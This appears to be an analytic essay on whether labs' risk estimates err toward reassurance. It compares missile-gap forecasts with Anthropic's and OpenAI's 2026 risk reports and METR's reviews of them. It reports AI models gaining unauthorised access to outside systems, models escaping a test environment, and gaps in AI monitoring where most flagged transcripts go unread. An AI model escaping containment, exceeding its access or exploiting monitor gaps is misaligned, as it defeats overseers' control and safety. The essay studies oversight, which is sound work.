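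The order roughly matches what each agency stood to gain. The Air Force would get most of the new missiles, while the Army would see money go to a rival service. The Navy's forecast fits this pattern less well, because a Soviet force that could destroy missiles on land would have strengthened the case for the Navy's missile submarines. Even the lowest forecast was much too high, so some of the Air Force's error came from something other than its budget.

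Howard Stoertz worked on estimates of Soviet missile forces at the CIA. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), the interviewer suggested that each military service had seen what it wanted to see. Stoertz had known several of the officers and thought most were sincere. Air Force officers believed any great power would sensibly build a large missile force, so when Soviet tests paused, they assumed the missiles were about to go into service. The Army and Navy saw no sign of missile bases and concluded there probably weren't any. Stoertz thought the Air Force had held on to its original estimate too long.

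If Stoertz is right, this was mainly a shift in belief or a selection effect, in that people who join a bomber command may already believe in large strategic forces. Stoertz had his own agency's reputation to consider, but he had little reason to excuse the Air Force. He was less impressed by a claim from Thomas Lanphier, who represented the maker of the American Atlas missile. Lanphier had told the head of the CIA that CIA staff knew of Soviet missile tests he hadn't been told about. The agency investigated and found no such tests.

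Contrary evidence had existed for some time. According to a history of the National Security Agency published by the Department of Defense, a group from all three military services reported in April 1960 that the Soviet Union had only one working launch site for intercontinental missiles. The official estimate at the time projected 140–200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 the agencies put the current force at only 10–25 launchers. Even that was probably too high, because according to their 1963 estimate, the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation missile at just four launchers.

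The agencies also underestimated some Soviet weapons. In 1961 they expected the Soviet Union to level off at 350–450 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could hit Europe and parts of Asia but not most of the United States. Two years later they had identified about 675 launch positions. They had overstated the weapons that could justify new American missiles while understating a large force aimed mostly at America's allies. A budget motive would help explain this, but so would poor information, which can produce errors in either direction.

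Satellite photographs largely settled the argument in 1961. They showed no missiles across large areas where analysts had thought there might be some, and the Air Force cut its forecast by almost two thirds, though the new forecast was still more than double the eventual number. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check estimates of its risk by direct observation. If a safety team exaggerated the risk from future systems, its estimate could go uncorrected for much longer than the Air Force's did, and a team that had the risk right couldn't prove it this way either.

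## How the labs' own risk assessments fared under outside review

A lab's claims about existing models are easier to check than its forecasts, because an outsider can study the same tests and logs and talk to the lab's staff. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times since 2025, so we can compare the company's judgement of several models with METR's.

### What a risk report has to decide

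When a lab releases a new model, it publishes a system card with the results of tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. In a risk report, the company argues for an overall conclusion about how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which might let them do serious harm unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit any damage.

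Safety researchers write much of the labs' own risk assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published on the company's alignment blog, concluded that misaligned actions by its models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. Evan Hubinger, one of the report's two internal reviewers, has given a much higher estimate of the risk, but his estimate is for future systems, and the report covered only the models of summer 2025.

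Chief executives, chief scientists, responsible scaling officers and safety committees decide whether a frontier lab goes ahead with a model, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is a co-founder, so he has one of the largest financial stakes in the company.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Anthropic also raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. In June, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 had given the alignment risk as "low", which the company corrected to "very low" 16 days later. Seven weeks after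 that correction, Anthropic rated the risk "low" for a group of models that included Mythos 5.

### Asking staff whether a model could replace them

Anthropic also assesses whether its models could dangerously speed up AI research. Under the policy it used in spring 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could either replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

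Anthropic used to check this with automated research tasks, but the tasks became too easy for its models. One task was to speed up a program that trains a language model. A fourfold speedup was enough to pass, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold. The company therefore began to rely more on its employees' opinions.

For the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and the lack of any public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated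 a whole field of research.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes the poll because its most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as fifteen who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

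Five of the 16 had initially given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more sceptical of the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic's summary counted that person as a "no". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

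Following up only the worrying answers can bias a poll even if everyone is honest. Suppose 4 of 16 people think the model could do the job, 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Six people then give the worrying answer, three of them by mistake. If the company talks to only those six, it will correct the three mistakes and report three instead of the true four, because nobody contacts the person who ticked the reassuring box by mistake.

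The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff first read that the survey was a main input in deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The key question was in a table about abilities the company didn't expect to see soon.

The people polled had a stake in the answer too. Most employees own shares, and a "yes" could have brought stricter rules for their own projects. But shareholders may also like to think the model is extremely capable, and researchers may not want to believe it could replace them. These interests are a good reason to want outside evidence, but they don't show which way the answers erred.

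Anthropic next polled 18 employees about Mythos Preview, a more capable model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on its tools. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but this time it didn't. If the one and the four were different people, 28% gave a worrying answer, close to the 31% who did so at first for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had reported as zero.

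Anthropic said its decision on Mythos Preview rested mainly on its responsible scaling officer's judgement, which was based on talking with staff and observing their work. It acknowledged that this basis was hard to show to outsiders.

### METR's verdict on misalignment

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

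This matters because limited capability is the part of the argument that will weaken as models improve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The risk of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If the next model has a 20% chance of being able to carry out the plan, the risk rises to 1%, even though its alignment and the safeguards are no worse.

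METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company left out of the public version. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of model activity a week and that staff read about 50 of them. The monitors could therefore easily flag a rare but serious problem without anyone reading the transcript.

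The October review was lightweight. METR relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions. Anthropic's safety staff had also admitted several of the weaknesses themselves. Their report lists limitations, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

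### Had AI doubled the speed of research?

The public version of the August report said that AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

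A difference of 0.03 matters here because Anthropic's policy gives two as its example of dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published its own estimate of the acceleration on the same day, November 5. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, but didn't try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October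 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

Estimates of how much benchmark progress has sped up depend on the method. In one estimate, Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

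METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October, and Anthropic's threshold counts only the part that AI causes. If the total pace had doubled, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8, and "not yet by a factor of 2" would still have been correct two months after Anthropic wrote it. If the pace had tripled, AI's contribution would be 1 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.6, well past the threshold. METR's findings therefore don't prove that the August statement was false. The problem is that the statement gave the public Anthropic's best guess but left out Anthropic's doubts about it.

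METR's findings also partly support Anthropic's earlier claim, in the Mythos Preview system card, that the model had improved faster than the previous trend for reasons other than AI-accelerated research. METR thinks such factors probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, perhaps less than a year away. But METR found in its report that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw early signs that this might change.

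On November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A company that only wanted to look safe could have kept arguing that it was just below the threshold of two. But a model that helps build its successor also sounds valuable to investors, and leaving a material fact out of a prospectus can be expensive, so commercial and legal motives could explain the announcement as well as candour could.

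### How far METR can be trusted

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it used free credits to run the company's models. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

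McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. That is a plausible reason to hide how a training method works, but a weaker one for telling the public "not yet" while the private report contained doubts, because Anthropic could have shared those doubts without revealing any technique.

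Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion. METR has therefore not confirmed the company's claim that safety takes about 6% of its research computing.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, has close social ties to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. One member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also cautions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier pilot with several companies, that the pilot was not designed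 to provide robust accountability.

METR needs the labs' cooperation to do its work, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future by criticising the redactions. This gives it a reason to be lenient, so its criticisms are stronger evidence than its agreement. But it may also be inclined to be harsh, since people who join an organisation that studies AI risk are usually already worried about that risk.

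### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, an environment that OpenAI had validated beforehand failed to contain its models. OpenAI's monitoring also did poorly under outside review that month. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks probing the system that watches OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the version used up to July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed the breach. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

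OpenAI was more cautious in its later assessment of Astra, concluding that it *might* have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and security without waiting to settle the question. That counts against a sceptical reading of "might" as a refusal to admit that Astra had crossed the line, because the uncertainty led to more precautions.

*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), which METR's president gave to a subcommittee, discusses the breach alongside similar patterns across the industry. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, and the company at first undercounted these incidents. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases on July 30. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed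 a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as resulting from a misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, which the critic Nathan Calvin included in a list of complaints about the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei agreed it could have been handled better and took responsibility.

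### Which way the errors ran

| What the company said | What emerged later | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: nobody polled thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold | One person never answered the question | Too reassuring |
| Anthropic: its rating for known chemical and biological weapons | Its filters had an eleven-month gap | Too reassuring |
| Anthropic: alignment risk was "low" (June summary) | It had meant "very low" | Too alarming, by its own analysis |
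| OpenAI: its test environment was secure | Models got out | Too reassuring |
| Anthropic: three unauthorised intrusions | There was a fourth | Too reassuring |
| Anthropic: the speed-up was below two | Its private report called more than two plausible | Too reassuring |
| Anthropic: the intrusions came from a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals | It retreated from this | Too reassuring |

Six of these seven errors made the danger look smaller. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance that at least six of seven would be too reassuring would be only about 6%. But reviewers look harder for hidden dangers than for needless alarm. If companies made both kinds of error equally often but reviewers found four reassuring errors for every alarming one, that chance would be about 58%. The cases are also not a random sample, and six of them come from one company, which has given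 outsiders unusual access.

The errors were mostly in the supporting evidence rather than the overall rating. In its May review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, and in its October and November reviews it agreed that the risk was low. Neither METR's agreement nor the absence of a catastrophe proves that the ratings were right. A year without a catastrophe is 99.9% likely if the annual risk is 0.1%, and 98% likely if it is 2%.

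### Safety staff, managers or method

Mistakes in method explain at least three of the errors that made risks look smaller. OpenAI misjudged its test environment, Anthropic's search missed some transcripts, and nobody noticed the gap in its filters for eleven months. All three could have happened without anyone saying something they didn't believe.

The August statement on acceleration is better evidence of a reporting shift, because Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version than in the public one. The people who drafted the private report weren't in denial, since they wrote the doubts down. Outsiders can't tell whether safety staff, lawyers or executives removed the doubts from the public version. The error in the letter to Congress is easier to trace to management than to the safety team, because the letter was written for a powerful audience and Amodei took responsibility for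 it.

Commercial pressure can also cause errors that look purely methodological. People have more reason to recheck a worrying result, which may delay a launch, than a reassuring one. In one small example, Anthropic followed up with five worried employees but not with the 11 others. Labs could reduce this bias by rechecking a random sample of reassuring results as thoroughly as the alarming ones. If they also recorded every correction they made before publication, reviewers could see whether the errors were mostly in the same direction before anyone outside looked for them.
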